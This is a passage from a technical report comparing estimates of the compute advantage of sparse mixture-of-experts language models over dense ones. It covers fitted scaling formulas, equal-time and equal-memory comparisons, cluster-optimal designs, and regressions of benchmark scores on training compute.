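Tian and colleagues make the firmest claim of growth, with fitted curves in which the multiplier rises with the compute budget for every sparse design they tested. The three sets of results imply quite different growth rates. For each tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier grows by 8% on Krajewski and colleagues' printed constants (15% on their stated figures), by 26% in Tian and colleagues' law at an activation ratio of 3.1%, and by 25 to 50% in the Apple law. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* gives a theoretical analysis in which added experts mostly change a law's constants and not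 its exponents, which would favour the low end of this range.

### A formula for the multiplier

Most scaling laws for sparse models predict loss, so the reader has to work out the multiplier from two such laws. Tian and colleagues modelled the multiplier directly, which they see as an advantage because a ratio of compute amounts should depend less on the training text than loss does.

The researchers first searched for the best learning rate and batch size for dense and sparse models separately, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At large budgets, the sparse models worked best with much larger batches and a slightly lower learning rate than the dense models. This is probably because each expert learns from only a fraction of the tokens in a batch, and so needs a bigger batch to get an equally reliable signal. A comparison that uses the same settings for both architectures will therefore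 handicap at least one of them.

They then varied one design choice at a time and combined the results in a single formula:

multiplier = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), with α = a + d log C

C is the compute budget and G is the granularity. Â is an adjusted activation ratio with the same saturating form that Clark and colleagues used for the number of experts. With the fitted constants, Â equals the activation ratio A plus 0.0163. The other constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

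Because Â is below 1, a more negative exponent means a larger multiplier. That is how compute enters: a bigger C makes α more negative. (The accompanying text describes d as positive, but only the negative value in the list of coefficients gives a multiplier that rises with compute.) Tian and colleagues do not state the bases of the logarithms. Base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity reproduce their other results, as the design they single out shows, with A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10²²:

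- Adjusted activation ratio: 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473
- Compute part of the exponent: 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 = −0.444
- Granularity part: −0.117 × 3.585 + 0.0167 × 3.585² = −0.205
- Multiplier: 0.0473^(−0.649) = 7.2

The paper reports "over 7x" for this case. Using the same logarithm bases gives a best granularity of about 11, within the paper's recommended range of 8 to 12, whereas natural logarithms would give 33.

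At a granularity of 12, the formula gives these multipliers:

| Activation ratio | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 3.1% | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11.2 |

Under this law, the advantage grows faster with compute in sparser models. Going from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP multiplies the advantage by 1.5 at an activation ratio of 25% and by about 3 at 0.8%. So even if all developers used sparse models, a single correction for sparsity would fit only models with similar activation ratios and compute budgets. The 0.0163 added to A also limits the multiplier to about 14 at 10²² FLOP, however many idle experts a model has.

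Expert size matters less. At A = 3.1% and 10²² FLOP, raising granularity from 2 to 12 increases the multiplier from 5.3 to 7.2, and beyond 12 the multiplier slowly falls. Most of the apparent conflict with Krajewski and colleagues, who found that finer experts always helped apart from the cost of routing, comes from different definitions of granularity. Tian and colleagues define it as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width, while the earlier definition amounts to four times the model's width divided by the expert's width. The earlier tests, from 1 to 16, therefore run from 0.5 to 8 on the newer scale, below the point where Tian and colleagues see the loss start to rise. Krajewski and colleagues did see worse results at an extreme setting of 64 in a very narrow model, where the router had more parameters than the active experts.

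Tian and colleagues also varied the number of shared experts (those that process every token), the placement of a few dense layers at the start, and the division of compute between attention and experts. None of these changed the multiplier much. Attention could take anywhere from 20 to 50% of the arithmetic with little effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, studied this division more closely in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*. They found that the best split follows a power law in compute and depends on sparsity. A design that is close to optimal at 10²⁰ FLOP may therefore need adjusting with more compute to keep its full advantage.

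The formula's good fit can hide its weaknesses. It treats the design choices as largely independent, a simplification that Tian and colleagues acknowledge their budget forced on them. They checked their training settings on activation ratios from 4.7 to 10.9%, but the largest multipliers come from much sparser models. They fitted the formula to multipliers below 6, and it predicted the higher ones well. But the architecture experiments stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, where a multiplier of 6 implies a comparison with a dense model trained with 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That comparison point comes from the fitted dense curve, so the held-back multipliers are partly extrapolations too.

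### Testing the prediction with a full-sized pair

This study stands out because the researchers tested their law by building a model based on it. The model, Ling-mini-beta, has 384 experts in each sparse layer, each only 384 units wide. The router picks 12 for each token, and one more expert is always active. This gives an activation ratio of 3.4% and a granularity of 10.7. Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same 1 trillion tokens. Each model used the learning rate and batch size that the earlier search had found best for its architecture. The dense model has 7.2 times as many active parameters, so equal performance would confirm a multiplier of about 7.

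The result was close to a tie, with the sparse model averaging 45.5 on a broad set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. According to the study's introduction, the sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, reached a lower final loss. But according to the detailed account of the training run, its loss remained about 0.01 higher and it can only "nearly match" the dense model. On a curve like Hoffmann and colleagues', a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about a sixth of the dense model's compute, so a multiplier measured at exactly equal loss would be closer to 6.

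A larger problem is that 7 is the ratio of active parameters. The ratio of operations is lower, because the part of attention's compute that depends on text length adds proportionally more to Ling-mini-beta, whose active layers are small. Both models support sequences of 8,192 tokens. If they were trained at that length, the dense model used 5.3 times as much compute as the sparse one, according to the attention formula in Tian and colleagues' appendix. At 4,096 tokens, the length used in the smaller experiments, the ratio is 5.9. The test therefore supports a multiplier of 5 or 6, or slightly less if the loss gap is real. The group's formula for the multiplier predicts 6.5 for this design at roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

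That is still a good result for a law fitted at budgets at least 17 times smaller, and it is hard to reconcile with the early studies. For a sparse model with 850 million active parameters and 512 experts, Clark and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of about 4.6, and it gives lower multipliers for larger models. But Tian and colleagues' pair provides only one comparison, at one size. Testing whether the advantage grows would require at least a second pair at a larger budget.

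The dense model learned faster at first and Ling-mini-beta caught up only gradually, so the same pair would have produced a smaller multiplier if both runs had ended early. Tian and colleagues take this as support for their explanation of the DeepMind result, which is that a fixed token count holds sparse models back because they do best with more tokens than dense ones.

### One budget, several multipliers

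The estimates are easiest to compare at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is near the range that all three groups studied. The values for Tian and colleagues assume a granularity of 12, and those for *Parameters vs FLOPs* come from its fitted law.

| Experts active | Tian and colleagues | *Parameters vs FLOPs* | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | – |
| 1 in 32 | 4.6 | 6.3 | – |
| 1 in 64 | 5.5 | – | 20 |

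The first two columns are reasonably close, given that the teams used different data, expert sizes and formulas, but the 20 is much higher. Tian and colleagues offer three reasons: Krajewski and colleagues defined granularity differently, used sparser models, and kept the same training settings throughout. Under Tian and colleagues' own formula, the first two account for little of the gap. Going from one active expert in 32 to one in 64 raises the multiplier only from 4.6 to 5.5, and setting the granularity to the value that Krajewski and colleagues favoured leaves it at 5.5. The remaining factor of nearly four would have to come from training settings, data and the extrapolated dense curve.

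Training settings could plausibly explain the higher estimates, since using one recipe for both kinds of model would inflate the multiplier if that recipe happened to suit sparse models better. The two teams that tuned their models more carefully got the lower multipliers. For budgets around 10²⁰ FLOP, a multiplier of 3 to 6 at common levels of sparsity therefore seems much more believable than 20.

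Moonshot's measurement suggests that even these figures may be slightly too high at the sparse end. For the change from one expert in eight to one in 48, with the shared expert included, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a compute saving of 2.0 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.4 times at 10²², whereas Moonshot measured 1.69 times. The comparison is loose because it assumes the best granularity for the formula, but it suggests that returns from extra sparsity diminish somewhat faster than the formula predicts.

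Developers have kept moving toward the sparser designs that these studies support. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes its architecture with the same three quantities as Tian and colleagues (activation ratio, granularity and the share of shared experts) and applies them to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Moonshot made its next model, Kimi K3, sparser again. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the company's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Moonshot credits that gain to the sparser design, two changes to the architecture, and better data and training recipes. It has not disclosed how many of the model's parameters are active.

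## The view that equal FLOP is not a fair comparison

A compute multiplier counts only the FLOP that a sparse model saves. A sparse model has several times more parameters than a dense model with the same training compute, so the developer also has to pay for more memory and for the extra time that processors spend exchanging data during training. Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training* that comparisons at equal FLOP therefore favour sparse models, which in practice get a larger training budget.

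The FLOP formula in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* would yield the same training compute for Meta's models if they had 8 experts per layer instead of 512.

*FLAME-MoE* (2025), which presents an open platform for training sparse models, makes a typical comparison of the kind Du and colleagues object to. At 8 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, its sparse models scored over 3 points higher on average than dense models with the same pretraining compute. One of the sparse models has 1.7 billion active parameters but 10.3 billion in total. How much of such a gain would remain if the dense model had the same training time, memory or data?

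### Why sparse models take longer per FLOP

The experts of a large model do not fit on one processor, so developers spread them over many. At every sparse layer, the processors send each token's activations to the processors that hold its chosen experts and then send the results back. The backward pass requires the same exchange. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other processors wait for that expert's processor to finish.

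GPUs also run small experts inefficiently, because they work fastest on large matrix multiplications. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) calculate the number of tokens each expert receives by multiplying the tokens in a batch by the experts each token uses, then dividing by the total number of experts. In one of their designs, a batch of 8,192 tokens passes through a layer with 96 experts and each token goes to two of them, so an expert receives about 171 tokens. A dense layer would multiply all 8,192 tokens by the same matrix. According to the paper, treating the experts' work as one large multiplication can overstate the hardware's efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

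Engineers measure these losses with model FLOP utilization, the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate used for operations the model requires. If two models have the same FLOP count, the one with half the utilization takes twice as long to train on the same machines.

### Equal training time

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) compares a sparse and a dense model, each trained on 130 billion tokens using 128 H100 GPUs. Both have 1.3 billion active parameters, but the sparse one has 6.9 billion in total, with 64 experts per layer and eight active. Their configurations were otherwise the same.

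The sparse model needed only about a third of the tokens, and therefore about a third of the FLOP, to reach the dense model's final performance. But it processed 23,600 tokens per second on each GPU, while the dense model processed 37,500. The dense run therefore takes about 7.5 hours and the sparse model catches up after about 4, so its advantage is a factor of 3 in FLOP but only 1.9 in time. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the slower speed to the memory that the extra parameters take up, and they expect better software to recover some of the lost speed.

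Du and colleagues at Apple compared sparse and dense models at equal training time. For each dense model, they set a budget of 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to optimal for dense models, and measured how long each training step took. They then trained the sparse models on the same number of processors for the same total time. The sparse models' steps were shorter, so these models completed more steps and trained on more tokens. The table shows the two larger comparisons, with FLOP calculated as six times active parameters times tokens. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

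| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | ZFLOP | English tasks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 19 | 57.3 | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| Sparse, 256 experts | 5.3 billion | 494 billion | 16 | 60.6 | 29.5 | 12.1 |
| Sparse, 256 experts | 9.4 billion | 285 billion | 16 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 12.0 |
| Dense | 29.6 billion | 592 billion | 105 | 62.7 | 47.0 | 18.9 |
| Sparse, 64 experts | 7.5 billion | 2,128 billion | 96 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 16.9 |

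The sparse models clearly win the smaller comparison, and they also won one with a 6.4-billion-parameter dense model. The larger comparison is close to a tie. The smaller advantage there could come from scale or from a less sparse design, and the Apple results can't separate the two. The sparse model in the larger comparison has only 64 experts per sparse layer, while the others have 256. In the 12.6-billion comparison, going from 64 to 256 experts added about two points on the English tasks and hardly changed the time per step.

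Routing added very little time in these models. Adding 64 experts to a 6.4-billion-parameter dense model made each step 13.6% longer, but it also raised the number of active parameters by 17%, because two experts process each token in the sparse layers. The extra arithmetic alone could therefore account for the longer steps. This is probably a favourable case, since only every fourth layer has experts, whereas all of OLMoE's layers do. Keeping the steps this short also took careful engineering. A step took 1.05 seconds with Du and colleagues' method of dividing the model among processors, compared with 1.98 seconds for one of the simpler methods they tried.

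Counting time instead of FLOP reduced the advantage of sparsity, by more than a third for OLMoE, but did not eliminate it in either study.

### Equal memory

A sparse model must keep every expert in memory, including those that most tokens never use. At 16 bits per weight, OLMoE's sparse model takes up about 14 GB and its dense counterpart under 3 GB, and training needs several times more for gradients and optimizer state. A developer with limited memory might do better with a dense model that fills that memory and uses all its parameters on every token.

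Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, tested this by fitting one law to both architectures:

L = a·Ê^δ·N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens and Ê the adjusted number of experts from Clark and colleagues' law. A dense model has one expert. The number of experts can change the constant and the exponent of both the size term and the data term. Under this law, the benefit from experts can therefore shrink as models grow on a fixed dataset, as Clark and colleagues found, and can also grow with more data. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted the law to more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters. They left the 30 runs with the lowest loss out of the fit, and the law's typical error on those runs was 0.0039.

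At equal FLOP, the fitted law predicts a lower loss for sparse models, and their advantage grows with the compute budget. A test with memory also fixed compared three models with 1.1 billion total parameters: one dense, one with two experts and one with four. The sparse models do 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token, so the same compute trains them on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. Both reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when the dense model had trained past its optimal number of tokens. A sparse model of the same total size also needs less compute to run, and it leaves more memory for long texts because it stores less data for each earlier token.

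This advantage disappears when memory is very limited relative to compute. The next table gives the optimal number of experts under the law when the finished model has to fit on a consumer graphics card (24 GB), a single H100 (80 GB) or eight H100s (640 GB). The values are for 16-bit weights, with room for about 16,000 tokens of context. A value of 1 means that a dense model is best.

| Training compute | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
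|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 1 | 16 |

An 80 GB card holds fewer than 40 billion parameters at 16 bits. The compute-optimal sizes that Ludziejewski and colleagues list extrapolate to a dense model of about 200 billion parameters at 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model that fits on the card is already far smaller than that, and a sparse model of the same total size uses even fewer parameters on each token. Eight cards have enough memory for sparsity to be useful again.

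The lower rows are long extrapolations from models of at most 5 billion parameters. Leading developers also don't face limits this tight. Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up about 2,000 GB at 16 bits each, so Moonshot must have planned to run it on many GPUs. The table matters more for people who want to run a model on their own hardware.

Ludziejewski and colleagues acknowledge that FLOP may not reflect training time when architectures differ. They argue that matching total parameters helps somewhat, because both models then have the same memory bottleneck.

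### Equal memory, compute and data

The sparse models in that test had the same memory and compute as the dense one, but they saw more text. Li, Lo and colleagues removed this difference too in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2026). The team, from Fudan University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. They first looked for a good design for each architecture, so that neither would lose because of a poor one.

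They measure sparsity by the active share of all parameters outside the vocabulary, which is higher than the activation ratio. At 2 billion total parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the sparse models beat the dense one when 15% to 48% of their parameters were active, with the best result at about 20%. Below 15%, they did worse than the dense model, whereas in comparisons that fix only FLOP, loss kept falling as models became sparser. With total size fixed, making a model sparser reduces the computation per token without adding any parameters.

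Li and colleagues measured performance in bits per character, a measure of error on text where lower is better. Their best sparse model scored 0.0064 lower than a dense model with the same compute, and 0.0049 higher than a dense model with 1.8 times as much compute. Interpolating between the two dense models on a logarithmic scale, as the Meta researchers did, gives a compute multiplier of 1.4. For roughly this sparse a design, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier between 2 and 3 when only FLOP is matched. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good part of the usual multiplier comes from the extra parameters.

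Li and colleagues included the second dense model to account for differences in hardware utilization. They reasoned that sparse models typically reach lower utilization in training, so a dense model could perform more operations in the same time. If utilization were almost halved, the 2-billion-parameter sparse model would perform slightly worse than the second dense model.

The best active share stayed near 20% at 7 billion parameters, and a series at 3 billion gave similar results. *Parameters vs FLOPs* had instead found that when total size is capped, the best sparsity rises with the cap. Li and colleagues suspect that the models in that paper had too little training, since their own compute budgets were about 9 and 30 times larger than the 10²⁰ FLOP they attribute to it. They may be right, but three model sizes between 2 and 7 billion parameters are too few to establish that the best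 active share is the same at every size.

The sparse model won at equal compute, but it needed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model to use that compute, because only 20% of its parameters were active. To make the data equal as well, Li and colleagues trained the sparse models on the text a dense model would have used, repeating it up to about eight times. The error on text rose only slightly, and the sparse models stayed ahead of the dense baselines. But the 7-billion-parameter models always did worse with more than two passes than with fresh text, and repetition lowered scores on tests of knowledge much more than on tests of reasoning.

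Benchmark scores of the 7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning show how much repeating training text can matter. The dense model had 1.9 times the compute of the sparse ones. The sparse model trained on fresh text still beat it on 12 of 16 benchmarks, but the one trained on repeated text beat it on only four. On MMLU, the dense model scored 31.3%, while repetition lowered the sparse model's score from 32.9% to 24.6%, about the level of guessing. Li and colleagues did not include a 7-billion-parameter dense model with equal compute in these tests, so their claim that sparse models win when memory, compute and data are all equal is based on error in predicting text.

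### The best design for a whole cluster

Developers of large models usually have a fixed number of GPUs for a fixed number of days. Sarkar and colleagues looked for the model with the lowest loss under that constraint. They fitted a scaling law to about 150 sparse models and combined it with a performance model that estimates how fast each design would run on a given cluster. In tests on real hardware, the estimated utilization was off by 9 to 13% on average.

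Sparsity here means the share of all parameters that are inactive on each token. With only FLOP fixed, the predicted loss kept falling as sparsity rose to 98.5%, the highest level in the data. But the time per FLOP on 512 GPUs also rose, by up to 1.7 times as sparsity increased and by up to 2.7 times as the experts became smaller.

Sarkar and colleagues considered a cluster of 32 B200 GPUs running for five days. A plan based on FLOP alone would choose the sparsest design, which is 98.5% inactive, and train it with 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That would require a utilization of about 11%, but designs that are more than 96% inactive run too slowly on this cluster to finish in time. When they gave each design only the tokens it could process in five days, the best sparsity was no longer at the edge of the range, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than at 98.5%. Under their fitted law, a reduction of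 that size is equivalent to using about 1.5 times as much compute. Across larger clusters and longer runs, the best sparsity stayed between 91.5 and 96.3%, so the active share was about 4 to 8% instead of 1.5%.

A larger example uses 256 GPUs for 20 days. The design with the lowest predicted loss is the one with 96 experts described above, which has 14.5 billion active parameters and uses 1.23 × 10²³ FLOP. The design that performs the most computation on the same GPUs in the same time has 32 larger experts and uses 1.94 × 10²³ FLOP, but its predicted loss is higher.

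Sarkar and colleagues also trained four sparse models with 66 to 250 billion total parameters to check the performance model, which ranked their speeds correctly. At equal FLOP, one model with small experts and 5.6 billion active parameters had a lower loss over much of the run than its closest rival, which has larger experts and 8.5 billion active parameters. At equal hardware use, the rival took the lead much earlier. By the end, the gap was within the noise of the curves, and Sarkar and colleagues call the result an early validation.

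All of these comparisons are between sparse models, so they don't show how much of the advantage over a dense model remains on a real cluster. The size of the penalty also depends on software, and Sarkar and colleagues describe theirs as fairly basic. The 20-day example is about 150 times the size of the largest run used to fit their scaling law, so the exact design is less certain than the general finding that the best sparsity is below the maximum.

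### Cost and prediction

The objection is convincing for a laboratory deciding what to build, which should care more about OLMoE's training-time multiplier of 1.9 than its FLOP multiplier of 3. But whether FLOP predicts capability is a separate question. Someone who knows only the FLOP count of a finished model will underestimate OLMoE's sparse model by a factor of 3 in dense-equivalent compute, however long it took to train. Even if the model is better because of its extra memory and communication, the FLOP count doesn't include them.

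Matching models on training time can make FLOP an even worse predictor of capability. OLMoE's sparse model uses 63% as many FLOP per hour as its dense counterpart on the same GPUs. Four of the five sparse models in Du and colleagues' main comparisons used 9 to 32% less compute than their dense counterparts and did as well or better on most tests. A forecaster who ranked those models by FLOP would mostly get the order wrong.

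If the multiplier drops to about 1.4 when total parameters and FLOP are both matched, then much of what a FLOP count misses is total size, and a forecaster who knew both numbers would make smaller errors. Clark and colleagues could likewise predict their models' loss from just arithmetic per token and total parameters. Li and colleagues' results on repeated text complicate this, because training on 100 billion tokens three times uses as many FLOP as training on 300 billion fresh ones. Repetition affects dense models too, but a sparse model of the same total size needs more tokens to use the same compute, so it is more likely to run out of fresh text.

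Hardware constraints also influence which sparse models developers build, and so which multipliers a forecaster encounters. Sarkar and colleagues' 20-day design activates three of its 97 experts, or 3.1%, counting the one that is always on. At that ratio, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of about 7 at 10²² FLOP. Their figure of 11 is for a ratio of 0.8%, and a model that sparse would probably run too slowly on such a cluster to be worth training.

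## The view that compute with a modest correction predicts well enough

Someone who compares models from many developers usually has little more than a rough FLOP figure for each, so the practical choice is to use that figure for sparse and dense models alike, with a small correction for sparsity or none. On this view, sparsity is one efficiency gain among many. Models trained on better data or released later also do more with the same compute, and these differences move models further from the compute trend than sparsity does.

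People more often work from this view than argue for it, and none of the studies discussed here defends all of it. Gundlach and colleagues give a number for the correction. The evidence on scatter comes from researchers who compared released models' benchmark scores with their training compute.

### Where a correction of 2 comes from

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain why training language models became so much more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested many components by removing them from a small transformer. For MoE, they relied on five published comparisons instead, because routing and load balancing are hard to implement and measure in small models.

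Gundlach and colleagues drew on five studies to put the gain from sparsity at no more than 2, and they used 2 in their totals. Riquelme and colleagues (2021) reported a gain of slightly less than 2 for image models. He (2024) compared models at equal FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues read those results as substantially less than 2. Li and colleagues' sparse models came close to dense models with about twice the compute. Muennighoff and colleagues reported a larger gain for OLMoE, but without a controlled comparison at equal FLOP. Tay and colleagues (2023) found that sparse and dense models scaled similarly, though their results were noisy. Gundlach and colleagues left a dedicated study of MoE scaling to future work.

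Li and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they matched total parameters as well as FLOP, which removes the extra size that a sparse model normally has. The reason for discounting OLMoE is also weak. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply that the best possible dense model could have matched the loss of OLMoE's dense baseline with only about 4% less compute, so a better baseline would barely have changed the factor of 3.

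The main objection to a correction of 2 is that published loss curves, such as those in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, imply 3 to 6. Those curves compare the architectures with each at its own best split between size and data, and the best split for a sparse model has far more tokens per active parameter than the best split for a dense one. The curves suggest about three times as many with one expert in eight active and six times as many with one in 32, while Tian and colleagues' formulas imply a bit more than twice as many for their design. An experimenter who trains both architectures at the dense model's ratio therefore undertrains the sparse model and measures too small a multiplier.

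Both numbers can be right for different designs. Mixtral 8x7B, a well-known sparse model from late 2023, runs two of its eight experts on each token. At that activation ratio, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of roughly 2, less than half the multiplier it gives when one expert in 32 is active. A correction of 2 is reasonable for the sparse models of 2023 but probably too small for much sparser ones such as Kimi K2.

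Gundlach and colleagues also didn't need a precise number for the MoE gain. Of their estimated 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, a factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with early transformers and a factor of 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data. Everything else, including MoE, contributes a factor of about 2.6. If the MoE gain were 6 instead of 2, the total would be about 10,000, and the first two changes would still account for 78% of it on a logarithmic scale, down from 88%. A forecaster comparing a particular sparse model with a particular dense one has much less room for error.

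### How far released models stray from the compute trend

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected data on 77 base models, meaning models that have not yet had instruction tuning. Their data include striking differences between dense models:

| Dense model | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 57.9% |
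| Pythia-12B | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP | 25.6% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 30.9% |

BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2 but scored far worse on a test where random guessing would score 25%. The gap is partly due to data, since Microsoft trained the Phi models on synthetic text. The FLOP figure for Phi-2 also leaves out whatever compute other models used to generate that text.

The 77 models belong to 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that combines correlated scores into a few summary measures. The first measure accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across their benchmarks. Within a family with a consistent training recipe, this measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained over 90% of its variation. Across families, compute predicted performance much less well.

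Their solution is to give each family its own line:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

θ is how quickly the family improves with compute, and ν is its starting level. Ruan and colleagues then convert each model's capability into the FLOP that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. The resulting figure works much like a compute multiplier, but it combines the effects of data, architecture and everything else that distinguishes a family.

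A larger sample shows just as much scatter. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted each model's score p on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because percentages flatten out near 0 and 100. They then regressed the log-odds on the release period, the developer and the logarithm of compute.

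A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. But compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and all the factors together explained 53%. The two most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, got as much from each FLOP as small developers got from about 60. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning may explain this spread.

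A sparsity multiplier of 2 to 6 looks small next to a factor of 41, and smaller still next to the range of compute in the sample, where models at the 95th percentile used over 1,300 times as much as those at the 5th. This comparison is the best argument for a rough correction, but it is an inference from the regression, and Mertens and colleagues make no claim about sparsity.

The argument has two weaknesses. Random differences between models average out in a large sample, but a bias doesn't. If most developers switch to sparse designs with a multiplier of 4, a trend fitted to dense models will underestimate nearly all the new models by about that factor. Data quality also may not matter more than sparsity when researchers isolate each one. Gundlach and colleagues looked at *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of training datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, and found that most older web datasets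 were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. *DataComp-LM* claimed a factor of 10 for its own new dataset. Ordinary differences in web data are therefore about as large as the effect of sparsity, and the spread of 41 must have other causes as well.

### Putting sparsity into the regression

A regression across released models could estimate the correction directly. Let C be training compute, t the release date in years, and S a variable that is 1 for a sparse model and 0 for a dense one. With logarithms to base 10, the regression is

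score = β₀ + β₁ log C + β₂ t + β₃ S + β₄ S log(C/C₀) + error

where the score is in log-odds and C₀ is a reference amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The coefficients mean the following:

- β₁ is the gain from ten times more compute in a dense model.
- β₂ is the gain from one year of progress at fixed compute. Dividing it by β₁ converts it into compute, so the yearly efficiency gain is 10^(β₂/β₁).
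- β₃ is the gap between sparse and dense models of the same date at C₀, where the compute multiplier is 10^(β₃/β₁).
- β₄ shows whether the multiplier changes with scale. If it is zero, one correction works everywhere. If it is positive, the advantage of sparsity grows with compute, and if it is negative, the advantage shrinks.

The errors matter too. If they are larger for sparse models, compute predicts capability less precisely for them even after the correction.

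With Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79, a multiplier of 2 corresponds to a β₃ of 0.24, and a multiplier of 6 to 0.61. If a dense model scores 50%, the equivalent sparse model would score 56% with the first multiplier and 65% with the second. These differences are large enough to detect in principle. If efficiency varies as much as their spread of 41 suggests and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, distinguishing a multiplier of 6 from one of 2 would take about 14 independent sparse models by conventional statistical standards, and distinguishing 3 from 2 would take about 100. Both estimates hold only if the sample has plenty of dense models and nothing else differs between the groups.

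A change with scale would be harder to detect. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the multiplier grows by 26% for each tenfold increase in compute at an activation ratio of 3.1%, which corresponds to a β₄ of about 0.08. The decline that Meta's researchers measured corresponds to about −0.19. When Mertens and colleagues ran a similar check on whether the gain from compute differed between release periods, their standard errors were 0.17 and 0.19. With that much uncertainty, the regression could not be used to distinguish a growing advantage from a shrinking one.

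Fitting a straight line could also produce a false result. Among 122 models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. If most sparse models in a sample are large, this flattening could wrongly appear in the regression as a declining advantage of sparsity.

None of the three large studies considered here isolates the effect of architecture. Ruan and colleagues include only one sparse model, Mixtral 8x7B, among their 77, and give no FLOP figure for it. Mertens and colleagues have no term for sparsity, so their estimate of a developer's efficiency includes any benefit from its sparse models.

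In the third study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In their model, a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. They then related capability to training compute:

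capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is the gain from compute, and b measures how good a model's algorithms are. A researcher could estimate the sparsity multiplier by comparing the average b of sparse and dense models released at about the same time. At Ho and colleagues' average slope of 0.168, a gap of 0.12 would mean a multiplier of 2, and a gap of 0.30 would mean a multiplier of 6. But they estimated the slope from only three families, all dense Llama models, and got values from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, a gap of 0.30 could mean a multiplier anywhere from 4.5 to 12. They also assume that better algorithms change b but not k, and say they lack the data to test this in detail.

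### Sparse models are also newer models

Release date is the hardest factor to separate from architecture. Ruan and colleagues' first collection, from May 2024, had one sparse model. The 20 newer models they added that September included DeepSeek V2 and Jamba, both sparse. Newer models also benefit from better data and training methods. If a regression leaves out the date, its estimate of sparsity's effect will include those improvements. If it includes the date but has few old sparse models or new dense ones, it can't reliably separate the two effects. With a correlation of 0.8 between sparsity and release date, the regression would need nearly three times as many models to estimate sparsity's effect as precisely as it could if the two were uncorrelated.

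Researchers also disagree about how fast efficiency improves. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it grows 2.1-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023, estimates 2.8-fold. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain between their first and last release periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The table shows how many months of general progress at each rate would match a given sparsity multiplier.

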